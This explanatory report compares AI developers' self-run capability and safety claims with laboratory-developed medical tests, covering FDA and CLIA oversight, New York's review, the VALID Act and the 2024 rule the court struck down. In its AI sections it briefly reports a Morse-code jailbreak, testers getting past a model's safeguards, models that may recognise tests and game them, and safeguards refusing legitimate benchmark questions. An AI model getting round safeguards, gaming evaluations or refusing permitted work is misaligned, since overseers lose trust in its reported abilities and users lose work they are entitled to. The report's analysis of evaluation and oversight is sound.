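# Developer-Run Capability Claims and Independent Verification in Frontier AI and Medical Diagnostics

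## What is a developer-run claim, and why compare AI models with medical tests?

A developer-run claim is a statement about what a product can or cannot do that rests on its maker's own tests. Much of the public evidence about frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time, consists of such claims. Developers publish their test results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. An older counterpart in American medicine is the laboratory-developed test (LDT), a clinical test that a single certified laboratory designs, makes and uses without selling it as a kit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many commercial test kits before sale but has mostly left LDTs alone, and a federal court struck down its 2024 rule to regulate them, as *LDTs in Flux* (2026) recounts. In both fields, people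 base serious decisions on figures that often only the maker has checked. Independent verification would mean that someone who neither made the product nor depends on the result confirms a specific claim about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes this for AI companies' safety and security claims, with auditors who have access to non-public information.

Galleri is a blood test that looks for traces of more than 50 types of cancer. GRAIL has sold it as an LDT since 2021 and had completed over 500,000 commercial tests by May 2026. GRAIL's *Understanding the Galleri Test* (2026) gives an overall sensitivity of 51.5%, meaning that the test flagged about half of the people with cancer in one study. The same document states that GRAIL itself determined the test's performance and that the FDA has not cleared or approved the test. Mogensen's *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle*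 reports that a panel of FDA advisers voted seven to two in September 2026, with one abstention, that the benefits outweigh the risks. GRAIL expects approval in the first part of 2027, according to MedTech Dive.

The AI developer Anthropic tested its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines, and used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, to mark the answers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% unaided and 64.7% with web search and other tools, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online extract of the system card.

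None of this makes either figure wrong, and the Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Are In Vitro Diagnostic Tests, and How Are They Regulated?* notes that some LDTs perform as well as FDA-reviewed tests or better. But a correct figure can still mislead. GRAIL's 51.5% comes from a case-control study, in which researchers ran the test on people whose cancer status they already knew. An independent review, *Galleri Test for the Detection of Cancer*, warns that comparing known patients with healthy people overestimates accuracy. It also reports sensitivity by stage, which matters because the test is meant to find cancer early. The test caught 16.8% of stage I cancers and 90.1% of stage IV cancers. In two trials on people who came for screening, GRAIL reports 39.3% and 30.7%. Those are "episode" sensitivities, which also count as misses the cancers that doctors find by other means in the months after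 a negative result, so the drop reflects this stricter count as well as any overestimate in the case-control study.

### Accuracy, and what a positive result is worth

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. A patient who tests positive wants to know how likely she is to be ill, which neither number measures. That probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the condition is among the people taking the test.

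Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a clinic uses it on 10,000 people of whom 1% are ill. Of the 100 ill people, the test flags 90. Of the 9,900 healthy people, it wrongly flags 5%, or 495. The clinic now has 585 positive results, and 90 of them are right: about 15%. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

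At a clinic where 20% of the people were ill, about 82% of the same test's positive results would be correct.

Miscalculating a test's predictive value has put patients at risk and may have harmed some. In June 2008, LabCorp began selling OvaSure, a test for early ovarian cancer that it marketed as a laboratory-developed test (LDT). The FDA rejected that label four months later because LabCorp had neither developed the test nor made its components, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts. Later evaluations found that the test's original developer, a Yale researcher, had miscalculated its predictive value. Only one in 15 positive results was right, and a positive result can lead to surgery to remove the ovaries. Galleri does much better, with a false positive rate of about 0.4%, but even a rate that low produces many false alarms when nearly everyone tested is healthy. ABC News' *Grail's cancer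 blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026) describes a large US study in which 287 people got a positive result. Doctors found cancer in 173 of them, and the other 114 were false alarms.

Laboratory medicine has separate terms for the different ways a test can fall short. Analytical validity is how accurately and repeatably a test measures its target, such as a chemical or a gene variant in a sample. Clinical validity is how well the result identifies or predicts the patient's condition. For example, a test can measure a protein accurately but still fail to show who has cancer. The Pew Charitable Trusts add clinical utility, which is whether using the test improves patient outcomes.

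AI needs an equivalent of this vocabulary but has no settled one. The usual measuring tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures accuracy on one mix of tasks under one set of conditions, and a user's tasks and conditions may be quite different. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's safeguards blocked many of them. The score was 93% when the blocked questions were passed to an older Claude model, and below 60% when they were counted as failures. Both figures are accurate, and a chemist should use the one that matches whether her own software passes blocked questions to another model.

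The more common mistake is to read too much into a narrow result. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes companies that test a model on multiple-choice science questions and then make sweeping claims about "reasoning" or "understanding". In medical-testing terms, they claim clinical validity after showing only analytical validity.

### That a model can, that it cannot, and that a safeguard works

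Developers make three kinds of claim about their models, and evidence that would settle one of them may be nearly worthless for another.

A claim that a model can do something is the easiest to support, since one genuine success may be enough. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer can check the formal proof line by line, whoever wrote it, but an outsider needs the logs to verify the 30 hours and how much help people gave. Most capability claims have no output that a computer can check this way. They rely on scores, so the evidence must also show that the answers were not in the training data and that the tasks represent the ability in question.

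Claiming that a model cannot do something means claiming that no reasonable way of using it would bring the ability out. Testing this claim depends on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, computing effort and tuning to draw out a model's best performance. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* describes what this involves: good scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and act), a web browser and code interpreter, many attempts at each task, reading the transcripts to find and fix spurious failures, and ideally some extra training on similar tasks. A developer who skips these steps can get a low score from a capable model.

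Chance alone can hide an ability too. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, the probability of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. If an ability appears in 1% of attempts, a test of 100 attempts will miss it 37% of the time. This calculation applies to one set of prompts and doesn't account for better prompts that nobody tried.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more pessimistic, holding that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The two positions conflict less than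 they appear to. Righetti's inference works when the test is much easier than the real task and the testers tried hard to help the model pass. A model that fails a textbook quiz even with help is unlikely to guide someone through laboratory work. But as models improve, they pass the easy tests, which can then no longer provide evidence that they are safe.

Outsiders also need to know how hard the testers tried to elicit a model's capabilities, but published reports give little detail about this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the weaker items in all the reports it compared. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a blog post, gives an example. Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with those of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models.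 The post guessed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse and asked the company to explain.

A claim about a safeguard is a claim about how well it works when someone is trying to break it. Average performance on ordinary requests is weak evidence for this, since an attacker looks for the exception. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. The evidence has to come from determined attacks, preferably by people who want to succeed. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) reports that US and British government institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and that the American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. Safeguards also block legitimate requests. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the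 questions on Humanity's Last Exam, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A safeguard, like a diagnostic test, therefore needs one figure for what it misses and another for what it wrongly stops.

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A low score for Fable on a hacking test could therefore mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the safeguards stopped the model from using it. The difference matters to anyone worried that the safeguards could fail.

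### Two ways to draw the comparison

Several authors have already proposed basing the oversight of hospital AI on laboratory regulation. Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024), in *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, used the oversight of clinical laboratories as the model for a scheme covering AI that supports clinical decisions. Jackson, Sendak and colleagues, in *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, proposed adapting the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), the US law under which laboratories are certified and inspected. ADLM, the professional association for laboratory medicine, takes a similar position in *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026). All three works concern AI in patient care. Writers on frontier models have more often drawn comparisons with other industries. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, for example,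 cites car crash ratings and financial audits. Applied to frontier models, the laboratory comparison suggests what to ask about a developer's claim, but it has no legal force and proves nothing about any particular model.

The comparison can run in two directions, depending on what plays the part of the laboratory's test.

| In the laboratory | If the model is the test | If the developer's evaluation is the test |
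|---|---|---|
| The patient's sample | A question or task | The model |
| The test result | The model's answer | The score the evaluation gives |
| The patient's true condition | The correct answer | What the model can really do |
| The natural outside check | Run the same tasks again | Try the evaluation on models with known abilities |

Comparing the model to the laboratory's test suggests checking a claim by replication, in which other people run the same test to see whether they get the reported result. This is fairly cheap. An Epoch AI researcher told Pillay in 2024 that running an evaluation could cost $1,000 to $10,000 per model. But a rerun has the same faults as the original benchmark. The same researcher estimated that about 10% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, had incorrect solutions at the time, and a second laboratory using the same answer key would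 have reproduced those errors.

Comparing an AI evaluation to a laboratory's test means checking the evaluation itself. Laboratories are checked through proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends them samples whose answers it knows and scores the results they report. An outside body could do the same in AI by giving an evaluation team models whose abilities it knows, including some hidden ones, and counting how many abilities the team finds. There is strong reason to check evaluations. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) cites a US government centre's judgement that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". It also describes a Microsoft Research study in which leading models often still guessed correctly on medical benchmarks after the researchers had removed the images that the questions were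 about. Repeating the original benchmarks would have confirmed the high scores without revealing this fault.

Some AI evaluators already measure their own errors. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a group of AI models to judge whether another model's responses break its rules. It tries to minimise the "false-safe rate", the share of rule-breaking responses that the judges pass as harmless, which in medical terms is one minus sensitivity. The earlier arithmetic applies here because well-trained models seldom break the rules. If judges with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity assessed a model that breaks the rules in 1% of its responses, they would flag 5.85% of responses, almost six times the true rate, and still miss a tenth of the real violations.

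### Where the comparison is weak

Diagnostic results can often be checked against a right answer. A biopsy or a year of follow-up will usually show whether a patient had cancer, though GRAIL cautions that an unconfirmed positive may mean that doctors did not look hard enough. Some AI tasks also have an answer key, but others do not. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, describes open-ended evaluations as having many possible correct responses, often in areas where objective grading criteria are hard to define. For the gravest risks, the right answer cannot be checked at all. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that nobody can actually check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so testers use proxies such as a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. Without confirmed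 cases, they cannot calculate a sensitivity.

A diagnostic test also has an intended use, which defines who should take it and what the result means. Frontier models have no such defined use. Tobey and colleagues quote a 2025 report in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that generative tools can do so many things "as to seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework". Without a defined use there is no defined population, so there is no prevalence to put into the formula.

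Medical tests change too, though less often than AI models. ADLM observes that regulators often evaluate a device once and expect it to perform consistently afterwards, whereas an AI system's performance can shift with its data and surroundings. The FDA regards the current Galleri test as a different product from the one in GRAIL's two main studies. According to ABC News, the company linked the new version to the earlier results by running it on frozen blood from the same participants. An AI developer can do something similar by testing a new model on the old questions, provided that they have not leaked into its training data.

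The most fundamental difference is that a blood sample behaves the same way whoever examines it, while a model may recognise a test and act differently. Marius Hobbhahn, who directs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Pillay that an evaluation can go wrong when the developer trains for it, or when the model itself optimises for what the test measures instead of what the testers meant to find out. Laboratory regulators know the first problem well, but their experience with blood samples doesn't prepare them for the second.

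## How did laboratories come to use their own tests without premarket review?

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical tests themselves, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates laboratories and the testing process (Congressional Research Service, 2017). When a company sells a test kit to a hospital, the FDA oversees the company and CMS oversees the hospital's laboratory. When a laboratory makes a test for its own use, usually only CMS is involved. The FDA says this is because it chose not to enforce its rules against laboratories, while the laboratories say those rules never applied to them.

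### The 1976 law and the FDA's restraint

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sort devices into three classes by risk. The Pew Charitable Trusts give a cholesterol test as an example of Class I, a pregnancy test of Class II, and a genetic test for selecting cancer treatment of Class III. Most Class I tests and some Class II tests can go on sale without premarket review. The others follow one of two routes. Premarket approval, the stricter route, requires the maker to demonstrate that the test is safe and effective. The 510(k) route mostly requires the maker to show that its test is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Both routes require evidence of analytical and clinical validity.

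The FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the agency's case for its since-overturned rule on LDTs, describes other duties that continue after a test goes on sale. Makers must list their products in a public database, report adverse events, and publish labelling that states the test's intended use, limitations and performance. They must also follow design controls, which are procedures for writing a test's specifications, confirming that the test meets them and evaluating later changes. Congress gave the FDA power over design in 1990, after the agency found that faulty design caused 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls between 1983 and 1989.

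The FDA generally enforced none of this for most LDTs. It calls this policy enforcement discretion, meaning that an agency chooses not to apply rules it says it has the power to apply, and acknowledges that the policy "developed as a matter of practice". Its reasons rest on what LDTs were like in 1976, when laboratories mostly made them in small volumes for local patients. Specialists did much of the work by hand, and the doctors who interpreted the results worked at the institution treating the patient. Many of the tests were for rare diseases or resembled well-understood commercial tests.

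Little of that description fits the biggest LDTs today. Companies market them nationwide and run samples from across the country in one laboratory. Complex software often produces the results, which doctors use to choose cancer treatments or to screen many people for common diseases. The definition of an LDT limits where a laboratory may run the test but not how many people may take it. Galleri, with half a million tests sold, therefore has the same status as a test that one hospital runs for a few children a year. The older kind of LDT still exists. In *LDTs in Flux*, van Wijk, of the University of California, San Francisco, describes measuring the drug busulfan in patients' blood so that doctors can calculate the next dose. Van Wijk knows of no FDA-cleared test that does this.

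### What CLIA requires of the laboratory

In 1967 Congress first set federal standards for laboratories working across state lines, and in 1988 it unified and expanded the federal programmes through CLIA, according to ADLM. Any laboratory that tests human samples for patient care now needs a CLIA certificate, and most of those doing more than the simplest tests are inspected every two years. LDTs fall into the high-complexity category by default, according to the CDC's *Test Complexities*.

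That category has demanding staffing rules, which the American Clinical Laboratory Association's *Complaint* (2024) sets out. (The association, which represents large laboratories, filed the complaint to begin its lawsuit against the FDA's rule.) The director must be a physician or hold a doctorate in a relevant science. The laboratory also needs a technical supervisor experienced in the kind of test it runs, and a clinical consultant who can advise doctors on which test to order and what the result means. Staff must calibrate the instruments, run control procedures and monitor quality continuously.

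The key provision for LDTs is section 493.1253 of the CLIA regulations (*Standard*, Code of Federal Regulations). A laboratory that uses an unmodified FDA-cleared kit must demonstrate that it can match the manufacturer's performance figures. A laboratory that uses its own test has no manufacturer's figures to match, so it must establish the test's performance itself before it reports any patient's result. It must determine the test's accuracy and precision, the smallest amount it can detect, how well it distinguishes the target from other substances, the range of values over which it works, and which values are normal. The laboratory must also establish any other characteristic the test needs in order to perform, and document the work.

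These named characteristics all concern analytical validity. CLIA does not require the laboratory to show the figures to anyone before it starts testing patients, so the first outsider to see them may be an inspector, many months later.

Private accreditors carry out many of the inspections, though a laboratory can choose government inspection instead. The best-known accreditor, the College of American Pathologists, has about 3,000 requirements and expects laboratories to validate any clinical claims they make for their own tests, according to the American Clinical Laboratory Association.

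CMS checks the accreditors by sending inspectors to a sample of the laboratories they have passed. In a worked example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Laboratory Requirements*, inspectors visit 200 laboratories and find serious deficiencies in 60. The accreditor had reported comparable problems in 22 of the 60 and missed the other 38, which is 19% of the 200. CMS must review an accreditor if this rate reaches 20%, so an accreditor could miss nearly two-thirds of the deficient laboratories without triggering a mandatory review. CMS can also open a review at a lower rate if it sees widespread problems.

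### How proficiency testing works

Proficiency testing checks a laboratory's answers directly. A CMS-approved programme sends laboratories samples to test several times a year. It counts a numerical result as correct if it is close enough to a target value. The target may come from a reference method or be the average of the participating laboratories' results, with outliers removed. When the target is an average, the testing cannot detect an error that all the laboratories share.

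The usual pass mark is 80%, and a laboratory that misses a round without a good reason scores zero. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory performs "unsuccessfully" if it fails two rounds in a row or two out of three. The first time this happens, CMS may order only training or technical help, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory cannot show that it has addressed the problem, or it has a poor record. Otherwise, CMS can suspend, limit or revoke the laboratory's certificate or stop its Medicare payments. A laboratory that loses its certificate for a type of test cannot resume that testing for at least six months and must first pass two consecutive rounds.

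This scheme catches very bad laboratories quickly but is slow to catch mediocre ones. Suppose each round has five samples, a laboratory needs four right answers to pass, and its errors are independent. A laboratory that gets 90% of samples right will fail about 8% of rounds and has only a 2% chance of failing at least two out of three. One that gets 70% right, which would be alarming in a test for a serious disease, will fail about 47% of rounds. It has a 46% chance of failing at least two out of three, so more often than not it would get through three rounds without a sanction.

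The laboratory does not know the answers, but its staff know which samples come from the programme. They could give those samples to the best technician, run them several times or compare results with another laboratory. The regulations forbid all of this. The usual staff must test the samples alongside patients' samples and the same number of times as those samples, and both the person who did the testing and the director must sign a statement that this was done. A laboratory that deliberately sends a sample to another laboratory can lose its certificate for at least a year. An AI developer preparing a model for a known benchmark is in much the same position as these staff.

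The system also has a large gap for LDTs. Formal proficiency testing covers only the substances and organisms on a federal list. For anything else, the laboratory must establish and maintain the accuracy of its procedures itself. If a laboratory develops a test for a new marker, that marker is unlikely to be on the list.

### One test under both regimes

Suppose a manufacturer and a laboratory each develop the same blood test for a protein linked to a cancer. The manufacturer sells its version as a kit that needs premarket review, and the laboratory runs its version as a laboratory-developed test (LDT).

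| What a patient might want to know | The kit, under FDA rules | The LDT, under CLIA |
|---|---|---|
| Does it measure the protein accurately? | The FDA reviews the evidence before sale | The laboratory establishes this before use; inspectors may look later |
| Does a high level mean cancer? | The FDA reviews the evidence before sale | The laboratory decides for itself |
| Has anyone checked the design, and later changes to it? | The maker must follow design controls | Inspections have no comparable focus on design |
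| What can her doctor read about it? | Standard labelling on use, limits and performance | Whatever the laboratory provides |
| Who else offers such a test? | A public FDA database lists the products | No national list exists |
| What happens when results go wrong? | The maker reports to the FDA, which pools reports | The laboratory investigates its own complaints |

The comparison understates the kit's oversight. The laboratory that buys the kit must also comply with CLIA, so the kit gets two layers of checking while the LDT gets only one. Under CLIA, a patient has good reason to think that competent people measured her protein, but no assurance that the protein predicts cancer. Similarly, an audit of an AI company's testing procedures could confirm that staff followed a careful protocol, but not that the score means what the company claims.

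Because there is no national list, the number of laboratories that make LDTs is uncertain. The FDA has estimated 650, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, while the American Clinical Laboratory Association has put the number at more than half of the 11,633 laboratories allowed to make them.

The FDA's investigation of biotin illustrates the practical disadvantage. Biotin is a vitamin that many people take as a supplement, and manufacturers also use it in immunoassays, which are tests that detect their target with antibodies. By comparing error reports from several manufacturers, the FDA discovered that high doses of the supplement were making certain immunoassays inaccurate. A single laboratory might have seen only an occasional odd result, or none. The FDA's *Biotin Interference with Troponin Lab Tests* warns that such errors can go undetected. Doctors measure troponin, a protein, when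 they suspect a heart attack, so a wrong result can be dangerous.

After error reports revealed the problem with biotin, the FDA used its product database to find commercial tests with the same weakness, and manufacturers redesigned several of them. It could not do the same for LDTs because they were not in the database, and in 2024 it still thought some laboratories might be offering tests with this fault. The FDA did not name an LDT that biotin had affected, so the example does not prove that one harmed any patient, but it does show why the agency could not find out.

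### The laboratories' account

The laboratories deny that the FDA ever had authority over LDTs that it was choosing not to use. The American Clinical Laboratory Association argues that an LDT is a professional service, and that using devices to perform it doesn't make it a device, just as using a scalpel doesn't make surgery a device. It gives the example of a test with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies chemicals by their mass. One scientist prepares the sample, runs the instrument and checks the output, and a second reviews the result before it goes to the patient's doctor. The laboratory sells no object in this process. The 1976 law defines a device as an instrument, machine, reagent "or other similar or related article", and the association takes "article" to mean a physical thing. It adds that the law lets the FDA request samples of a device or order its maker to repair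 it, and that neither power makes sense for a service.

The FDA replies that the definition of a device does not depend on who makes it, and that many LDTs use the same materials and technology as commercial kits, for the same purposes. This is a good argument for treating the two alike, since a wrong result does the same harm wherever the test was made, but it is weaker as evidence of what Congress intended in 1976.

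The history also favours the laboratories, though less clearly. According to their association, the FDA first suggested that it had this power in 1992, sixteen years after the law passed. If the agency was right, thousands of professionals had been openly breaking the law all that time. The association also cites a House report on the 1988 CLIA bill, which named two federal programmes that regulated laboratories and did not mention the FDA, though a committee listing programmes for laboratories might well leave out one for devices. The FDA points to a 1973 regulation that counted "systems" among diagnostic products, but the association takes "systems" to mean finished products, not services. A federal court sided with the laboratories in 2025.

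The laboratories' case is weaker on the separate question of whether CLIA provides enough oversight, because CMS, the agency that administers CLIA, disagrees with them. In *Americans Deserve Accurate and Reliable Diagnostic Tests, Wherever They Are Made*, Shuren and Hughes (2024), writing for the FDA and CMS respectively, stated that CMS lacks the expertise to make sure that tests work. They also opposed expanding CLIA to cover this, because it would duplicate the FDA's system.

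Some laboratory directors want that expansion. In *LDTs in Flux*, Genzen, of ARUP Laboratories, rejects FDA oversight but suggests adding clinical validity to CLIA's requirements and having CMS or the accreditors publish which LDTs each laboratory offers, perhaps with key performance figures. Genzen argues that much of this information already exists because accreditors require laboratories to keep lists. Genzen and supporters of the FDA's rule identify some of the same gaps, so on this view their dispute is largely about which agency should fill them.

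### New York's own review

New York State has reviewed LDTs since 1991. Its Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (CLEP), part of the state health department's Wadsworth Center, examines both analytical and clinical validity (*Frequently Asked Questions about LDTs*). Any laboratory that tests samples from New York, even one in Texas, needs a state permit and must either submit its LDTs for review or obtain FDA clearance for them. *CLEP Releases LDT Review Data* reports that 77% of the 2,665 applications received from 2018 to 2020 came from outside the state, so New York's rule also covers many tests that patients elsewhere receive.

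The Wadsworth Center's *Tiered Evaluation of Laboratory Developed Tests Policy* (2023) sets the depth of review according to risk, which depends on whether the laboratory has a good record with the method, whether the result is critical to diagnosis or treatment, and how much harm a wrong result could do.

- A high-risk test cannot go into use on New York samples until the reviewers have fully approved it.
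- A moderate-risk test gets conditional approval, and the laboratory can offer it while the review continues.
- A low-risk test gets approval without a technical review, provided that the laboratory holds the right permit.

A laboratory's record matters a great deal in this scheme. If the method is well established at the laboratory, even a test that could lead to a fatal error counts as moderate risk, so patients can receive it before the reviewers have finished. The state may also postpone that review indefinitely. This is how a small programme handles its applications, which had reached more than 15,000 by March 2020, including changes to existing tests. As a result, a test can be "approved in New York" even though no reviewer has studied its evidence in depth.

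Of the tests that New York's reviewers had approved by September 2021, 54% had needed at least one request for further documents or clarification. The state charges no separate fee for a review and covers the cost through permit and related fees. It also reviews LDTs that use AI. A public search tool from the state's Wadsworth Center shows which laboratories perform which approved tests, but there is no such list for the country as a whole.

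New York has dropped one of its own checks, a separate proficiency testing scheme. Paxton reports that in 2015 the state decided to accept results from CMS-approved programmes instead, after laboratories had pressed for the change and the state had looked for ways to cut costs.

Outsiders disagree about how far to trust New York's review. The FDA's 2024 rule would have waived the agency's own premarket review for LDTs that New York had approved, on the reasoning that the state's checks on validity reduced the risk of inaccurate tests (Gibson Dunn, *FDA Final Rule on Laboratory Developed Tests*, 2024). The consumer group CSPI objected in *FDA finalizes much-needed rule to regulate laboratory-developed tests* that state programmes may lack the expertise to replace the FDA. The conditional approvals lend that objection some support. Still, laboratories across the country have submitted tests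 to New York for more than thirty years, which suggests that outside review of LDTs is workable.

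## Why did the attempt to close the gap fail, and what oversight is left?

The FDA spent more than thirty years trying to do nationally what New York does for samples from its own residents. It drafted guidance, then waited for Congress, and in 2024 issued a binding rule. On 31 March 2025 a federal court struck down the rule, holding that the agency has no legal authority over tests that laboratories run as a service. Most LDTs face the same oversight as before, which at the federal level is CLIA alone.

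### From a draft guide to the VALID Act

The FDA made its 1992 claim to authority over LDTs in a draft compliance guide. Laboratories objected at once and the agency backed down, according to *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the lawyer Papagiannopoulos's account of the later court case. The FDA assured laboratories that it did "not intend to routinely exercise its authority over home-brew ...". In 1996 and 1997 it repeated the claim in a rule about the reagents that laboratories buy to build their own tests, but again did not regulate the tests themselves.

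In 2010 the FDA announced it was reconsidering, and in 2014 it published draft guidance that would have phased in regulation over nine years. Two years later the House Appropriations Committee told it to stop and to work with Congress on a law instead. The FDA gave way in January 2017 and published a discussion paper instead of final guidance. In 2020 the general counsel's office at its parent department questioned in a memo whether the FDA had this power at all. The laboratories later attached that memo to their complaint.

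The most serious attempt at a law was the VALID Act (Verifying Accurate, Leading-Edge IVCT Development Act), which members of Congress introduced in 2020, 2021 and 2023. It would have created a new legal category, the "in vitro clinical test" (IVCT), covering both commercial kits and LDTs. Regulation would then not have depended on whether an LDT was a "device", the question that later decided the court case.

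By 2022 the bill sorted tests into three risk tiers, based on how much harm an undetected wrong result could do and how well other safeguards would limit that harm. High-risk tests would have needed full premarket review, moderate-risk tests would have had a lighter route to market, and low-risk tests would have needed no review before use. Most tests already in use would have stayed on the market without review.

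VALID also offered "technology certification", under which the FDA would have approved a developer's methods instead of each test. A developer would have submitted one representative test from a group that used the same technology, together with its procedures for validating the rest. If the FDA was satisfied, the developer could have introduced other tests in the group without separate review. High-risk tests would generally not have qualified. Certification would have saved reviewers a great deal of time, but the FDA would have had to trust the developer's later work, and a laboratory that validates nine tests properly can still miscalculate the predictive value of the tenth. The equivalent in AI would be to approve a developer's methods for testing a skill such as hacking, and then accept its scores for later models without a fresh check.

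Citeline's *ACLA Rejects FDA As A 'Clinical Validity' Judge* reports that the laboratories' association and the kit makers' association both accepted that Congress should design a new system. But the laboratories objected to giving the FDA wide discretion to decide whether an LDT was valid, which was the main point of the VALID Act. Some members of Congress backed the rival VITAL Act, which would have declared LDTs a professional activity under CLIA alone. VALID came closest to passing in 2022, when a Senate committee attached it to a bill renewing the fees that companies pay the FDA. Congress renewed the fees without it that September and also left it out of the year-end spending law.

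### What the 2024 rule would have done

Without a new law, the FDA relied on the existing one. Its regulations already classed "in vitro diagnostic products", which are tests on samples from the body, as devices. In a rule published on 6 May 2024, the FDA added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to that definition. The agency regarded this as a clarification, but the real change was that it would start to enforce device law against laboratories. Jones Day's *Judge Blocks FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests* (2025) describes a five-stage phase-in over four years.

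| Stage | Start | What laboratories would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2025 | Report adverse events and corrections, and keep complaint files |
| 2 | May 2026 | Register, list their tests, and follow the rules on labelling and investigational use |
| 3 | May 2027 | Follow quality-system rules, including design controls |
| 4 | November 2027 | Submit high-risk tests for premarket review |
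| 5 | May 2028 | Submit the moderate- and low-risk tests that need premarket review |

Under this timetable the FDA would have had error reports and a national list of tests well before it reviewed any test's evidence. It had lacked both when it tried to trace the biotin problem.

The agency also promised to hold back from enforcing some of the requirements against several groups of tests:

- Tests already on the market on 6 May 2024 would have escaped premarket review and most quality-system rules, provided that the laboratory made only limited changes to them.
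- Tests with New York's approval would have escaped premarket review.
- Tests that a health system's own laboratory ran for its own patients, to meet a need that no FDA-authorised test met, would have had much the same relief as existing tests.
- "1976-type" LDTs, which specialists perform by hand with components legally sold for clinical use, would have escaped all the requirements.

Laboratories would still have had to put tests in the first three groups on the national list and report errors. But each exemption was itself a policy of enforcement discretion, and the FDA reserved the right to change it, so a laboratory that relied on one had no more legal certainty than it had had since 1976.

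The FDA estimated that over 20 years the rule would bring $3.51 billion a year in benefits and cost $1.29 billion a year, with future amounts discounted at 7% a year. Most of the benefit would come from fewer patients suffering illness or injury because of faulty tests. The central estimates give a net gain of $2.22 billion a year, but the benefits could range from $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion and the costs from $566 million to $3.56 billion. The lowest benefit combined with the highest cost would give a net loss of $2.57 billion a year. The benefit depended heavily on how many LDTs were faulty and how much harm they did, which the FDA was trying to estimate without a reliable inventory of the tests.

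Papagiannopoulos reports that the FDA expected the rule to affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories, and about 10,013 new tests each year. Together, laboratories would have paid more than $1 billion a year to comply. That averages over $800,000 each, though large commercial laboratories would presumably have paid far more than small ones. The FDA conceded that prices might rise and that laboratories might have less money to develop or improve tests.

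### The court's reasoning, and how well it holds up

The American Clinical Laboratory Association sued within a month of publication, and the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, followed in August. Judge Sean Jordan of the Eastern District of Texas decided the two cases together. He accepted the laboratories' argument that everything in the statute's definition of a device is a physical object, while an LDT is a professional service.

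The FDA had replied that the object was the "test system", meaning the reagents, instruments and other components that together produce a result. The judge answered that the agency had invented this term and that it blurred a real distinction between a COVID-19 test kit, which a company packages and sells as a set, and laboratory equipment, which staff bring together temporarily to do a job. Like the laboratories, he compared an LDT to surgery, such as fitting a pacemaker, and also to a radiologist's reading of an X-ray.

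This comparison is less convincing than the judge's reading of the definition. The FDA regulates the X-ray machine and the pacemaker themselves. With an LDT, the laboratory designs the combination of reagents, instruments and software that produces the answer, and no federal agency has to examine that combination before patients rely on it. The laboratory does the radiologist's job and much of the machine maker's. A defender of the ruling could fairly reply that surgeons also invent new operations, which the FDA doesn't review either, however harmful they might be.

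The judge's second main argument was that Congress had built a separate scheme for laboratories. If the FDA had held power over their tests since 1976, he reasoned, the 1988 law that created CLIA would have been largely or entirely pointless. That goes too far, because a hospital laboratory that runs an FDA-cleared kit is subject to CLIA today, and nobody thinks the FDA's review of the kit makes CLIA pointless there. The FDA argued that CLIA covers how proficiently a laboratory performs a test, while device law covers whether the test's design yields clinically valid results. This is an accurate description of what each regime checks, but it does not prove that Congress gave the FDA authority over the design of laboratories' own tests. On that question, the FDA's decades of inaction hurt its case. The agency claimed to have asserted its authority continuously since 1977, but the judge found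 no such claim before 1992.

He also agreed with the laboratories that Congress was unlikely to have made a whole profession into lawbreakers, and added that violating device law can be a crime.

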